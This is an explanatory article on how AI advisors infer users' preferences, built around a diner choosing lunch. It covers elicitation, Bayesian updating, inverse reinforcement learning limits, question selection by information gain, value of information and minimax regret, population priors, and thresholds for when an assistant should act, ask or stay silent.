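# How AI advisors learn what their users want: accuracy, effort, autonomy and intrusiveness

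## What must an AI advisor learn about its user?

An AI advisor is a computer system that recommends choices to a person, or carries them out, based on what that person wants. Music and shopping recommenders are simple examples. Assistants built on large language models, the programs behind current chatbots, can give advice on almost anything, including moral questions. To suit its advice to a particular user, the system needs a user model, which is whatever it stores or infers about that user's preferences, values and circumstances. Users answer few questions and correct few mistakes, so the user model always has gaps. A designer can fill them by making the advisor ask more, which takes the user's time, watch more, which reduces privacy, or guess more, which leaves the user with less control or worse advice.

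*Ethical Issues with Artificial Ethics Assistants* (O'Neill, Klincewicz and Kemmer, 2022) describes a diner called Flora who could use such a system. She is at a restaurant with friends, discussing climate change, animal welfare and diet, when the waiter comes to take their order. The menu has locally sourced roast beef, chicken that is probably from a factory farm, salmon, and vegan quinoa. Flora usually orders whatever sounds most appetising, and the beef tempts her, but she cares about animals and the environment and would like to do the right thing. She has to order without knowing whether fish feel pain or which dish took the most resources to produce. Her friends' arguments have also made her begin to wonder whether she was wrong to rank human welfare so far above animal welfare.

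"What Flora wants" could mean several things. Right now she wants the beef. On reflection she values animal welfare, though she has not settled how much it should count against her own pleasure. What she does may match neither her reflection nor her resolutions. O'Neill and colleagues point out that even if Flora had concluded that she ought to be a vegetarian, she might give in and order the roast beef.

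An advisor that sees only Flora's lunch orders cannot tell why she chose them. If she has eaten beef at most of her recent lunches, she may care little about cattle, in which case moral advice about beef is no use to her. She may care a good deal but have weak self-discipline, and might then welcome a reminder before the waiter arrives. Or she may care about the climate but believe, wrongly in the chapter's example, that local beef has a smaller carbon footprint than imported salmon, and so need correct information. Even a user model that accurately records her inclinations could mislead the advisor. She may sympathise more with cows than with chickens but regard this as a bias that she does not want the advisor to act on.

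O'Neill and colleagues call a system for this kind of problem an "artificial ethics assistant". A shorter name is "moral advisor", which is meant to help a person judge or act better by their own moral values.

The gap between what people say they value and what they choose also appears outside morality. Chen, Zheng and Zhu (2026), in *Abstract Priorities, Concrete Rewards*, looked for it in a public dataset in which 1,396 people first stated how much seven qualities of a chatbot answer mattered to them, including factuality, creativity and safety, and then rated 29,347 answers from 21 language models. People who gave a quality high priority did favour models that other participants perceived as strong on it, but they did not favour answers that scored higher on the researchers' text measure of that quality. Concrete requests were more informative. Participants who had asked for shorter answers,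 even in earlier conversations, rewarded length less in their ratings. The mismatch may reflect flaws in the text measures as much as in people's self-knowledge, a possibility the researchers take seriously, and choosing lunch is very different from rating chatbot answers. But if the pattern carries over, an advisor choosing from a menu would learn more from "no factory-farmed chicken" than from "animal welfare matters to me".

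An advisor can usually find the best decision without fully knowing its user's preferences, as Boutilier (2002) observed in *A POMDP Formulation of Preference Elicitation Problems* (a POMDP is a mathematical model of decisions made step by step under uncertainty). Some preferences don't affect the decision. If the kitchen has run out of salmon, for example, the advisor doesn't need to know whether Flora likes salmon to choose her lunch.

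Suppose Flora would, on reflection, give animal welfare a weight of *w*, between 0 and 1, and taste a weight of 1 − *w*. In this invented example, the beef gets 9 out of 10 for taste and 2 for welfare, and the quinoa gets 5 for taste and 9 for welfare. The beef then scores 9(1 − *w*) + 2*w*, or 9 − 7*w*, and the quinoa scores 5(1 − *w*) + 9*w*, or 5 + 4*w*. The scores are equal when *w* is 4/11, about 0.36. Once an advisor knows that *w* is above 0.5, it gains nothing by finding out whether it is 0.6 or 0.9, because the quinoa wins either way. The advisor must also have its facts right. If the cattle lived well and the beef deserves 5 for welfare, the scores are equal at 0.5 instead, and Flora should have the beef if her *w* is 0.4.

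A user may also have no settled *w*. *Vision* (2026), a paper on assistants that offer help unprompted, acknowledges that a user may have no fixed preference between two actions, or may decide for reasons the assistant can't access, so asking more questions may not make its predictions steadier. Flora is revising her values as she talks, and her weights may also depend on where she is. In another of the chapter's scenes, her grandmother has cooked chicken for her, and on similar occasions Flora has regretted forgetting about the cook's feelings. *Cold-Start Personalization via Bayesian Adaptive Questioning* (2026) likewise notes that the same user may prefer rigorous derivations in mathematics and intuitive explanations in biology.

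### Five ways of learning a person's values

O'Neill and colleagues list five ways in which a system could acquire a picture of its user's values:

- Flora completes a survey in which she states her priorities, marks which considerations she finds morally relevant, or judges made-up cases.
- The system asks her specific questions to fill gaps in its model of her views, for instance whether fish count for as much as cattle.
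- The system observes her choices and infers her values from them.
- The system combines her choices with those of other people and infers her values from correlations in the population.
- Flora gives feedback on the system's judgements and recommendations.

The 2022 chapter described some of these as quite futuristic and the existing attempts as very rudimentary. Researchers have since built versions of them for everyday tasks, usually combining several. The system in *Cold-Start Personalization via Bayesian Adaptive Questioning* treats the user's preferences as a hidden state that each answer partly reveals, and it uses knowledge of how preferences go together across users. *After Talking with 1,000 Personas* (2026) starts with simulated users, language models that play people with particular preferences, and then adjusts the assistant to its real owner through light feedback on the owner's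 device. *Latent Preference Modeling for Multi-Session Personalized Tool Calling* (2026) relies mainly on observation, and instructs the language model to assume that a value the user often chose in the past is the user's preference. This rule is sensible enough for a hotel room or a train seat, but if Flora had mostly eaten beef, it would return beef even when she had begun to have doubts about eating it.

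An AI advisor can infer what its user wants from the preferences of similar people, an approach used early on to recommend restaurants. In an interview with the website Edge, the MIT computer scientist Pattie Maes said that a diner wants recommendations from people like her and has little use for the average of what everyone does. Her group's software worked that way, and a site called Boston Eats let visitors enter the Boston restaurants they liked. A moral advisor would have to decide which people count as similar, since diners who share Flora's taste in restaurants may not share her view of factory farming. O'Neill and colleagues suggest comparing Flora with people who agree with her on other moral questions and having the advisor show her what those people commonly believe about a vegetarian diet.

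### Where the subject comes from

Elicitation means learning people's preferences by asking them questions or offering them choices. Decision analysts have long used it to obtain a utility function, which gives a numerical score for how good each possible outcome is for a person. Computer scientists who wanted to automate elicitation found its length a problem. Chajewska and Getoor (2013), in *Utility Elicitation as a Classification Problem*, called it long and tedious. They proposed matching each new user to a cluster of utility functions already on file, and tried this on a small database from prenatal diagnosis. Ha and Haddawy (2013), in *Problem-Focused Incremental Elicitation of Multi-Attribute Utility Models*, added that long elicitation can be undesirable when the stakes are low or time is short. (Both papers date from the late 1990s but were uploaded in 2013.) Other researchers were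 writing "interface agents", programs that learned to sort a user's mail or manage a calendar. Maes described these agents, which she modelled on a personal assistant, in "Agents that Reduce Work and Information Overload", in Communications of the ACM (1994). Brandeis University's lecture notes on the article, *Agents*, list her four sources of learning: imitation of the user, feedback, explicit instruction and advice from other agents. In the 2010s, philosophers proposed AI advisors for moral decisions. Among the proposals that O'Neill and colleagues discuss, Savulescu and Maslen (2015) imagined a program that would prompt the user through a moral decision and warn them when stress or lack of sleep was likely to impair it; Giubilini and Savulescu (2018) considered learning from a user's judgements about scenarios; and Lara and Deckers (2019) proposed a "Socratic Assistant" that would test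 the user's beliefs in dialogue.

### What the user gives and what it costs

The mail and calendar programs illustrate two kinds of evidence. Explicit feedback is what the user says on purpose to inform the advisor, such as an answer, a rating or a correction. In the system described in *Learning Interface Agents* (Maes and Kozierok, 1993), a user could look through a report of what the agent had done and tell it not to repeat a particular action. Implicit feedback is what the advisor infers from behaviour that wasn't meant to inform it. The same agent learned when its user ignored a suggestion and did something else, or opened messages in a different order from the one it had proposed. Implicit feedback takes no effort from Flora, but it is harder to interpret. If she dismisses the quinoa, she may be rejecting the moral argument for it, or she may have had a bad quinoa salad on Tuesday.

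Maintenance effort is the work of keeping the user model correct after it is built. Maes and Kozierok objected to earlier mail programs, in which users wrote their own sorting rules, partly because users had to maintain the rules as their habits changed. Change in a user's preferences over time is called drift.

Researchers disagree about what intrusiveness includes. Middleton's *Interface agents*, a review of 1990s systems, ranked monitoring as the least intrusive way to learn about a user, and also as generally the hardest. That ranking makes sense if only interruptions count, but less so for a moral advisor, which could log Flora's lunches and table talk without ever interrupting her. The log could still reveal her ethical views to a future employer or landlord. Intrusiveness is better defined as the burden that both observation and interruption place on the user, so a silent monitor can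 be very intrusive.

Two further terms, initiative and autonomy, concern who decides. An advisor takes initiative when it acts or speaks unprompted. Maes and Kozierok let the user control this with two confidence thresholds. Above the lower one the agent offered a suggestion, and above the higher one it acted without waiting for approval. Autonomy is the user's capacity to decide by her own values and reasons. Engineers often call software "autonomous" when it has a good deal of initiative, but more initiative in the advisor can leave the user less autonomy. An advisor that ordered the quinoa without asking Flora might serve her values and still leave her unable to explain the choice.

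### Four designs at one lunch

Designers can combine the five ways of learning in many proportions, but four simple designs show the range of possibilities. The form has Flora state her values in advance and applies them when she needs advice. The questioner asks her a question when it is unsure what to recommend. The observer infers her preferences from her behaviour. The discussion partner helps her reason about the choice without predicting her answer.

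Suppose Flora spent half an hour last Sunday filling in a questionnaire about food and animals. At the restaurant, the advisor can use her answers to recommend a dish immediately, without asking her anything or having a record of what she has eaten. A long questionnaire is less intrusive than constant observation, but it takes more work, and she has to repeat that work whenever her views change. They changed while she was eating the bread today, so Sunday's answers are already out of date. Shortening the questionnaire to ten questions would save most of the half-hour, but would probably leave out the question about factory-farmed chicken.

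The observer spares Flora the questionnaire and keeps up with new behaviour by itself. To do so, it needs a continuing record of what she eats, which becomes more sensitive as it grows. Watching her also doesn't guarantee useful advice. Middleton reports that users followed only two of the 129 suggestions made by Open Sesame!, a program that observed them and offered to automate their repetitive tasks; the patterns it found did not carry over well from one situation to another. An observer with more initiative could place Flora's order before the waiter reached her. This would save her another minute, but a mistake about her values would then get her the wrong meal rather than just a bad suggestion.

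The questioner might need to ask Flora only one well-chosen question, such as whether she would give up the beef for a dish she expected to enjoy much less. In the arithmetic above, her answer could show whether *w* is more or less than 0.36, which would settle the matter. But the question interrupts her mid-conversation, and she may not know the answer.

The discussion partner suits that uncertainty best because it could present the case for each dish and let Flora weigh them. It is also the slowest of the four, and a waiter is waiting for her order. It still needs some model of its user. O'Neill and colleagues picture an assistant that draws its arguments from the values Flora already holds. If she is a utilitarian, it would offer her utilitarian arguments for going vegetarian, going vegan or continuing to eat meat, but it would first have to learn that she is one.

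## How can a few answers or choices reveal a preference?

An advisor can learn a good deal about Flora from three lunch orders, but only if it starts with some assumptions about her. It needs a list of the preferences she might have, a probability for each one, and a rule for how a person with that preference would order. The starting probabilities are called the prior, and the probabilities updated to reflect her orders are called the posterior.

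The shortest useful list has two entries: Flora puts animals before taste, or the reverse. A meatless dish gives her one more unit of utility than a meat dish if animals come first, and one unit less if taste does. Suppose the advisor's prior for "animals first" is 0.3, perhaps because three in ten similar diners put animals first.

Flora won't always order the dish she prefers. She might be in a hurry, misread the menu or copy a friend. The logistic rule is a common way to allow for this:

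P(she orders the meatless dish) = 1 / (1 + e^(−*βd*))

Here *d* is how much more utility the meatless dish gives her, and *β* is her reliability, meaning how consistently she chooses what she prefers. With a reliability of 0 she chooses at random, and with a very high one she almost always chooses the dish she prefers. When the two dishes differ by one unit of utility, she orders the one she prefers 73% of the time if her reliability is 1, and 55% of the time if it is 0.2.

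Bayes' rule combines the prior with the order. Take a reliability of 1 and one meatless lunch. A Flora who puts animals first would have ordered it with probability 0.73, and a Flora who puts taste first with probability 0.27. The posterior for "animals first" is therefore

(0.3 × 0.73) / (0.3 × 0.73 + 0.7 × 0.27) ≈ 0.54.

This posterior becomes the prior for the next lunch. Each meatless order multiplies the odds on "animals first" by e^*β*, and each meat order divides them by the same number. That number is about 2.72 at a reliability of 1 and about 1.22 at a reliability of 0.2.

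| Meatless orders so far | Probability of "animals first", reliability 1 | Probability of "animals first", reliability 0.2 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.30 | 0.30 |
| 1 | 0.54 | 0.34 |
| 2 | 0.76 | 0.39 |
| 3 | 0.90 | 0.44 |

After the same three lunches, one advisor would be fairly sure that Flora puts animals first, while the other would still think it more likely that she puts taste first. They start from the same prior and differ only in their assumption about how reliably her choices follow her preferences. The second advisor would need to see fifteen meatless lunches in a row to reach a probability of 0.90 that she puts animals first. An advisor that gave the two reliabilities equal chances would put that probability at 0.68 after the three lunches.

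The calculation also treats each lunch as separate evidence. If Flora ate all three at the same vegetarian café because her friend works there, the advisor could learn almost nothing from her orders about whether she cares about animals, since a diner who puts taste first would also have had to order a meatless dish. The advisor needs to know what was on the menu as well as what she ate.

### Why behaviour alone does not settle the matter

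Watching for longer solves part of the problem. If Flora ordered meatless dishes at 73 of her next 100 lunches, the advisor could discard the reliability of 0.2, which predicts about 55 such lunches or about 45. But it still couldn't separate reliability from strength of preference, because the logistic rule contains only their product, *βd*. A mild preference with careful choices can produce the same orders as a strong preference with careless ones. The difference matters if the advisor has to decide how much taste Flora would give up for a meatless dish.

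Flora would also order meatless dishes at about 73 lunches in 100 if she put taste first and had a reliability of −1, meaning that she tended to order whichever dish she liked less. Any sensible designer would rule out this explanation, but could not do so from her choices alone, even after observing a thousand more lunches.

This is a small instance of a general result in inverse reinforcement learning, the study of how to infer an agent's goals from its behaviour. Armstrong and Mindermann (2018), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, considered an observer who knows the environment and the person's policy, which is the action the person takes in every possible state, and so has nothing left to learn by watching. The observer tries to split the policy into a reward function *R*, which scores every action in every state from −1 to 1, and a planner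 *p*, which turns a reward function into a policy and represents all of the person's rationality and biases. A pair (*p*, *R*) is compatible with a policy π if *p*(*R*) = π.

Their first theorem states that for every policy π and every reward function *R*, there is a planner *p* such that *p*(*R*) = π. The one-line proof lets *p* be the planner that produces π whatever the reward is. Flora could want anything, and some form of irrationality would still explain her orders. An observer acting on the person's behalf could therefore do very badly. Its regret is the gap between what it achieves and the best it could have achieved for a given reward function. Borrowing a result from Everitt and colleagues, Armstrong and Mindermann note that whatever the observer does, some reward function makes its regret at least half of the worst regret possible.

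Researchers already knew of other, less serious ambiguities. For example, doubling every reward doesn't change a person's behaviour, but it doesn't change their ranking of the options either. An observer can resolve other ambiguities by watching a perfectly rational person act in enough different environments. More environments don't resolve the ambiguity between wants and irrationality, because it comes from not knowing how rational the person is.

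The obvious remedy is Occam's razor: among all the explanations that fit, prefer the simplest. The surprising part of the paper is that this doesn't work either. Armstrong and Mindermann measured simplicity by the length of the shortest computer program that outputs the pair. In any programming language that can express a few basic operations briefly, they proved, three absurd pairs lie within a small constant of the simplest pair that fits. Applied to Flora, these are:

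- She wants nothing, and carries out her lunch habits regardless.
- She wants, at every moment, to do exactly what she does, and she does it perfectly.
- She wants, at every moment, to avoid what she does, and she always picks the worst action by her own standard.

They also proved that if (*p*, *R*) fits the behaviour, so does (−*p*, −*R*), where −*p* does with a reward what *p* would do with its opposite. The reversed pair is about as simple as the original, so a preference for simple explanations barely helps to distinguish a Flora who loves animals from one who hates them but always acts against her own wishes. In a talk on the work, Armstrong gave "humans are fully rational" as the kind of explanation that simplicity favours, since it makes every decision the best one available.

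Armstrong and Mindermann argue, but do not prove, that a pair people would accept as reasonable is noticeably more complex than the simplest ones. A reasonable pair has to specify how large each bias is in each situation. People from different cultures explain the same behaviour differently, and one person's judgement of what is rational can change after hearing an argument. Thinkers have also spent a very long time looking for a simple way to separate wants from errors, and have not found one.

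A defender of Occam's razor can reply that these points show only that a reasonable account of a person is complex. The behaviour it explains is complex too. If people have desires that they pursue imperfectly, the shortest program for their behaviour might include those desires, and a preference for simple explanations would then identify them. The argument also seems to prove too much, because it would apply to physics as well. Someone could "explain" the history of the universe by taking every event as an initial condition and adding laws that do nothing, yet physicists still get good results by preferring simple theories.

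However, the comparison with physics is weaker than it looks. A physicist mostly wants correct predictions. If an advisor only had to predict Flora's next lunch, it could ignore the problem, because every compatible pair predicts the same order. But when the advisor has to help her, the pair and its reversed twin lead it to recommend opposite dishes, and the twin takes only a few more symbols to write down. The conjecture may well be false, but the proof about reversed pairs would still hold.

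Designers work around this result by adding what Armstrong and Mindermann call "normative assumptions". These are beliefs about which rewards are likely and what counts as roughly rational, and no amount of observation can supply them. Armstrong and Mindermann point out that people constantly judge each other's wants and mistakes and often agree, so they must already share some of these assumptions. The logistic rule with a positive reliability is also a normative assumption, because it assumes that people choose what they prefer more often than not.

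This is quite a strong assumption, and it can fail badly because the rule treats every error as random, while many human errors are systematic. Suppose Flora does put animals first but gives in and orders beef whenever she can smell the grill. After three beef lunches, an advisor that assumed a reliability of 1 would lower its probability for "animals first" from 0.30 to 0.02. It would mistake a weakness for a preference, and more beef lunches would lower the probability further. Some researchers therefore infer particular biases, such as putting too much weight on immediate rewards, together with the preferences, which helps if the person's bias is one of those they include.

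Knowing more about what people are likely to want may not remove the difficulty. *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2024) finds that its formal analysis stays largely the same when the observer has prior knowledge of the true reward. The person's beliefs are also unknown. *The Limits of Predicting Agents from Behaviour* (2025) examines how well an observer can predict an AI system when it is unsure of both the system's model of the world and its rewards. The same uncertainty applies to Flora, whose order could be based on a mistaken belief about local beef.

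Asking Flora what she wants is usually the best practical approach, and her answers make the absurd explanations much less plausible. The theorem still applies, because answering a question is also behaviour. When Flora says she cares about animals, the advisor has to assume that she understood the question, knows her own mind and isn't trying to impress her friends. Armstrong and Mindermann mention that even the order of survey questions can change what people report about their values. Still, the assumptions needed to interpret her answers are often easier to defend than those needed to infer her preferences from what she eats for lunch.

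### Choosing the next question

The advisor can apply Bayes' rule to an answer just as it does to an order. Suppose Flora answers a direct question with a reliability of 3, so her answer matches her preference about 95% of the time. One answer would then raise the advisor's probability from 0.30 to 0.90, as much as three lunches did at a reliability of 1. A few answers can therefore replace a long record of behaviour, provided the advisor picks its questions well.

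A popular method is for the advisor to ask the question with the highest expected information gain. The advisor measures its present uncertainty by entropy, −Σ *p* log₂ *p*, where *p* is the probability of each possible preference. Entropy is 0 bits when the advisor is certain and 1 bit when it has two equally likely possibilities. For each candidate question, the advisor works out how much entropy would remain after each possible answer, averages these amounts weighted by how likely each answer is, and subtracts the average from the present entropy. The difference is the question's expected information gain.

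Value of information instead scores a question by how much it is expected to improve the decision. The advisor works out how good its best recommendation is now and how good its best recommendation would be after each possible answer. The question's value is the average improvement across those answers. A question has zero value if every answer would lead to the same lunch recommendation, even if the answers would tell the advisor more about the user.

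The two methods can disagree even in a very small case. Take the advisor that has seen three meatless lunches and puts the probability of "animals first" at 0.9. Return to the dish scores from the earlier example, in which *w* is the weight Flora gives to animal welfare, the beef scores 9 − 7*w* and the quinoa scores 5 + 4*w*. Let "taste first" mean a *w* of 0.2, with probability 0.1. "Animals first" might mean 0.6 or 0.9, with probability 0.45 each. The advisor can ask one question, and for simplicity Flora will answer it correctly:

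- Does animal welfare matter overwhelmingly more to you than taste? She says yes only if *w* is 0.9.
- Would you rather have the beef than the quinoa, all things considered? She says yes only if *w* is 0.2.

The question about overwhelming importance splits the possibilities almost evenly and yields 0.99 bits of information. The question about beef yields only 0.47 bits, because the answer is probably no. An advisor that maximises information will therefore ask whether animals matter overwhelmingly. But the answer can't change Flora's lunch. The quinoa is clearly the better choice if she says yes, and it is still better if she says no, because her expected *w* would be about 0.53, well above the 0.36 at which the dishes tie.

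The question about beef could change her lunch. She has a one in ten chance of saying yes, and the advisor would then switch from a dish worth 5.8 to her to one worth 7.6. The expected improvement is 0.1 × 1.8, or 0.18 points, which is small and may or may not justify interrupting her, but is more than zero. Choosing by information gain can easily waste the only question when the decision is a single lunch, and makes more sense when the advisor will use the answer for many later decisions that it can't yet foresee.

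Both methods depend on the prior. A third approach, minimax regret, which Boutilier and co-authors developed for preference elicitation in the 2000s, uses no probabilities. The advisor only keeps track of which preferences are still possible. For each dish, it calculates the most Flora could lose compared with the best dish for her, and it recommends the dish for which this worst loss is smallest. If *w* could still be 0.2, 0.6 or 0.9, she could lose up to 5.9 points with the beef (if *w* is 0.9) but at most 1.8 with the quinoa (if *w* is 0.2), so the advisor recommends the quinoa.

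The advisor can choose questions by the same standard, picking the one that minimises the worst loss that could remain after the answer. Asking whether animals matter overwhelmingly could leave a worst loss of 1.8, while asking about the beef would leave none. Here minimax regret agrees with value of information, but the two differ when one possibility is very unlikely. If the advisor thought there was a one-in-a-thousand chance that *w* was 0.2, the question about beef would be worth only 0.0018 points on average, but minimax regret would still select it. This makes the method cautious, sometimes too cautious, because it can take up Flora's time with questions about preferences that hardly anyone has. But it also guarantees that she can't lose more than the stated amount, even if her preferences are unusual, as long as they are still on the list.

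### Borrowing a prior from other people

An advisor with a flat prior can learn Flora's preferences only from her own answers and choices. If it knows which preferences tend to go together in other people, it can use one answer to improve several predictions. A diner who refuses factory-farmed chicken may be more likely to want free-range eggs, so the advisor could raise its probability for the eggs without asking.

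*Cold-Start Personalization via Bayesian Adaptive Questioning* describes CAPE, a system for "cold starts", where there is no history of the user. CAPE learns correlations between preferences from other users' complete preference profiles. It updates its probabilities by Bayes' rule after each answer from a new user, then predicts the whole profile, including preferences it never asked about. For example, if a user strongly rejects a conversational tone, CAPE next asks about formal definitions, which people with that dislike tend to want, whereas it asks a user who likes a conversational tone about humour.

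The researchers tested it on medical, mathematical, commonsense and social reasoning problems. They used 100 problems of each type, with 50 simulated users per problem, and held back a fifth of the problems for testing. A user might care about any of 20 to 30 features of an answer, such as formality or the use of examples, but on average cared about only two to four. The system could ask five questions about the 15 most relevant features. A language model then wrote an answer to fit the predicted profile, and another graded how well the answer matched the user's true preferences. Scores were scaled so that 0% is an answer written with no knowledge of the user's preferences and 100% is one written from the user's full profile.

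CAPE scored between 77% and 87% across the four sets. A system that asked no questions and assumed everyone had the population's average preferences scored between 72% and 82%. Asking five questions added only about four to six percentage points. Most of the advantage over an uninformed answer came from knowing what people generally wanted.

The particular choice of questions mattered even less. When CAPE picked its questions at random but still used the correlations, its grade on a five-point scale fell by only 0.01. By another measure, careful selection closed 24% of the gap to a full profile after five questions and random selection closed 21%, so careful selection saved the user the equivalent of one question. Without the correlations, performance stayed close to the population average no matter how many questions the system asked. Each user cared about so few features that most isolated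 questions were about something that didn't matter to them.

So how an advisor chooses its questions, which seems so important in the lunch example, may matter little when it has a good prior and can ask several questions. The experiment doesn't test that example directly, though. CAPE's rules selected questions to reduce uncertainty, and the experiment didn't compare them with value of information or minimax regret. The lunch example also involves two dishes and time for one question, while the system in the experiment had five questions and 15 features.

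Asking questions badly can produce worse results than asking none. The researchers also trained a language model with 8 billion parameters to ask questions by trial and error, rewarding it only for the quality of the final answer. It scored below the population average on three of the four sets. On the mathematics problems, it asked every user the same sequence of questions, whatever they replied. CAPE used only about 12,000 parameters, so the language model clearly didn't do badly because it was too small. *Cold-Start Personalization via Bayesian Adaptive Questioning* attributes the difference to CAPE learning from each separate preference in a profile, while the language model had to learn which questions had helped from a single score at the end.

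These numbers come from simulated users with fixed preferences, who gave short and consistent answers. Real people contradict themselves and change their minds, and the researchers acknowledge that they did not test this. The preferences were about how to present an answer to a well-defined problem. The experiment did not cover moral preferences, such as how someone weighs animal welfare against the pleasure of eating meat, and we don't yet know whether those correlate as neatly.

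A designer without profiles of real people can try inventing some. *After Talking with 1,000 Personas* does this for assistants that offer help unprompted. The researchers took 1,000 fictional adults from a dataset based on US census statistics and had a language model write a week of activities for each. At suitable moments an assistant offered help, and the model generated the persona's response, including whether the help was welcome and how the assistant should have offered it. The researchers labelled the resulting 100,000 or so training examples with five kinds of preference: when to interrupt, which areas of life to prioritise, how much control the user keeps, how to phrase things, and how to adapt to the setting.

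They then trained a small language model on these examples. In simulation, the untrained model chose correctly between speaking and staying silent 14% of the time. Training on the assistant's responses alone raised this to 39%, and adding the labelled preferences raised it to 82%. The labels seem to have taught the model what to pay attention to, though this evidence comes only from simulated people. Overall quality ratings rose less, from 0.80 to 0.92 on a 0-to-1 scale.

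Going from 10 simulated personas to 100 brought the largest improvement, but going from 100 to 1,000 brought no clear gain, and two of the four measures fell slightly. The researchers suggest that the extra personas mostly repeated preferences already in the data. This is a weakness of simulated populations. A language model may give a thousand fictional diners different jobs and home towns, but only the few opinions about meat that it is most likely to generate.

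The results also depended heavily on which model played the user. The same trained assistant timed its help correctly 88% of the time with GPT-4.1, which had also helped create the training data. It did so 55% of the time with Claude Sonnet 4 and 40% with Llama 3.1 70B. A prior learned from simulated users therefore partly reflects how the simulator behaves, and the simulation alone can't show which simulator is closest to real people.

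The study with real people is more reassuring, but it is weak evidence. Thirty-four participants, 29 of them under 35, compared pairs of responses in short illustrated stories and preferred the personalised one in 62% of comparisons. But the personalised responses were tailored to simulated personas the participants knew nothing about, so the 62% doesn't measure how well the system learned what any participant wanted. The same people then had ten interactions with an assistant that adapted to their feedback, one that didn't, or one that alternated between the two. The adaptive version got higher average ratings on measures including trust and satisfaction, but the groups were too small for a firm comparison, as the researchers acknowledge.

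The participants' comments showed that people tended to care about the same aspects of an assistant's behaviour, such as timing and control, but wanted different things within each. This is perhaps the most useful finding for an advisor like Flora's. If food is similar, the advisor can learn from a population that diners think about taste, price, health, animals and the climate. These are good things to ask about, but the advisor can't learn from the population which of them Flora would put first.

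### Users who differ from the population

A prior based on other people saves the typical user time, partly by disadvantaging unusual users. Suppose that Flora moves to a town where only 2% of diners put animals before taste, and the advisor there uses 0.02 as its prior. At a reliability of 1, three meatless lunches now raise the probability that she puts animals first to 0.29 instead of 0.90. It would take four such lunches to bring the probability above 0.5, and six to reach 0.89. The advisor is right to require more evidence for a rarer preference, and most of its users benefit. But if it stops after three lunches or three questions, it will tend to give the people in that 2% advice suited to the majority.

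Correlations can make this worse. Suppose most diners who refuse beef for the animals' sake also refuse fish. If Flora refuses beef but thinks that fish feel little, her honest answer about beef will make the advisor's prediction about fish less accurate. The more confident the advisor is in the correlation, the less likely it is to ask her about fish. Predicting several preferences from one answer works for users with common combinations of views but can produce several errors for users with rare ones.

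Average scores can hide such users. CAPE's percentages are averages over simulated people, and before the test the researchers removed features of an answer that fewer than three users cared about, to keep their statistics sound. This removed some of the preferences that a population prior handles worst. They also removed the most common features, which would have made the task easier, so the filtering didn't only favour the system.

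Some preferences may be missing from the list. If the advisor's only hypotheses are "animals first" and "taste first", and Flora avoids beef because of a promise to her late grandfather, then the true explanation has a prior of zero. Bayes' rule cannot raise a probability of zero, so the advisor will attribute her behaviour to the wrong explanations and may give one of them a very high probability. Minimax regret doesn't help, because its guarantee covers only the preferences on the list. A designer can reserve some probability for "none of these" and let users answer in their own words, but the advisor then needs a way to turn those words into a new hypothesis.

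*Cold-Start Personalization via Bayesian Adaptive Questioning* recommends telling users when a response rests on inferred preferences and letting them correct the inference. This works best for mistakes that the user can see. Flora can object if the advisor recommends the beef, but she may never find out that it left the salmon off her list of suggestions because people who refuse beef usually refuse fish.

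## When should the advisor ask, act or stay silent?

In the earlier example, the advisor put the probability that Flora cares most about animals at 0.76 after her second meatless lunch. Suppose it also puts the probability that she wants today's meatless meal at 0.76, and the waiter is at the table. The advisor could order for her, ask her first, or stay silent and let her order for herself. The best choice depends on that probability, how bad a wrong order would be, and how much a question would bother her.

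In the 1990s, software designers disagreed about whether to build programs that acted for the user, like Maes's mail and calendar agents, or to improve the menus and buttons with which users did things themselves. *Principles of Mixed-Initiative User Interfaces* (Horvitz, 1999) proposed combining the two approaches and listed twelve principles for interfaces in which the user and the program share the initiative. Under these principles, a program should estimate how likely the user is to have a particular goal, weigh the benefits and drawbacks of acting on that estimate, and ask a question if the answer would settle an important doubt. It should also wait until the user can spare the attention, and be easy to dismiss.

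Horvitz applied the principles in LookOut, an add-on for Microsoft's Outlook email program. Each time the user opened a message, LookOut estimated the probability that the user would want to check the calendar or make an appointment. Its text classifier had learned from about 1,000 messages, half of them related to the calendar. LookOut did nothing when the probability was low, asked the user when it was in a middle range, and opened the calendar and filled in an appointment when it was high.

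### Thresholds for acting and asking

To find where these ranges begin, Horvitz compared four outcomes. The user either has the goal or doesn't, and the program either acts or waits. If *p* is the probability that the user has the goal, the expected utility of acting is

*p* × u(act, goal) + (1 − *p*) × u(act, no goal),

and the expected utility of waiting is

*p* × u(wait, goal) + (1 − *p*) × u(wait, no goal).

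Acting becomes the better choice once *p* passes the value at which the two are equal. Let *B* be the benefit of a wanted action, u(act, goal) − u(wait, goal), and let *H* be the harm of an unwanted one, u(wait, no goal) − u(act, no goal). The threshold is then

*p*\* = *H* / (*H* + *B*).

Suppose a right order for Flora's lunch is worth 10, a wrong order −20 and silence 0. Then *B* is 10 and *H* is 20, so the threshold is two thirds. At a probability of 0.76, ordering the meatless meal is worth 0.76 × 10 − 0.24 × 20 = 2.8, which is better than silence.

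Asking may be better still. Suppose that a question lowers Flora's result by 3 and that she answers it correctly. The advisor will then order the right dish, and she gets 10 − 3 = 7. This is more than the 2.8 she can expect without the question, so the advisor should ask. Before subtracting the 3, her answer raises the expected result from 2.8 to 10. Its value of information is therefore 7.2, and the advisor should ask as long as the question lowers her result by less than that.

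The more certain the advisor is of what the user wants, the less it gains by asking. Ordering the meatless meal without asking is worth as much as asking when 10*p* − 20(1 − *p*) = 7, so *p* = 0.9. Above 0.9 the advisor should order the meatless meal, and below 0.1 it should order the beef.

Now suppose the harm from asking her a question is 12, perhaps because a friend is telling her bad news. Asking is then worth −2, which is worse than silence. The advisor should order if it gives one of the dishes more than a two-thirds chance of being right, and otherwise stay silent. At 0.76 it would order the meatless meal. Increasing the harm from a question has therefore lowered the confidence at which the advisor acts from 0.9 to 0.67. A user who hates being interrupted will have more decisions made for her, unless the advisor also counts deciding without her as a harm.

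The result changes again if the kitchen will swap a wrong dish, and the delay and embarrassment lower the meal's value to Flora by 4. A wrong order then leaves her with 6 instead of −20, so ordering at once is worth 0.76 × 10 + 0.24 × 6 = 9.04, more than asking is worth. Under these terms, a question that lowers the value by 3 is never worthwhile. The advisor would order the likelier of the two dishes, so it would be wrong at most half the time, and the average reduction from swapping would be at most 2.

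| Probability that she wants the meatless meal | Order it now | Order it now, mistakes cost 4 to put right | Ask, at a cost of 3 | Ask, at a cost of 12 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.50 | −5 | 8 | 7 | −2 |
| 0.76 | 2.8 | 9.04 | 7 | −2 |
| 0.90 | 7 | 9.6 | 7 | −2 |
| 0.95 | 8.5 | 9.8 | 7 | −2 |

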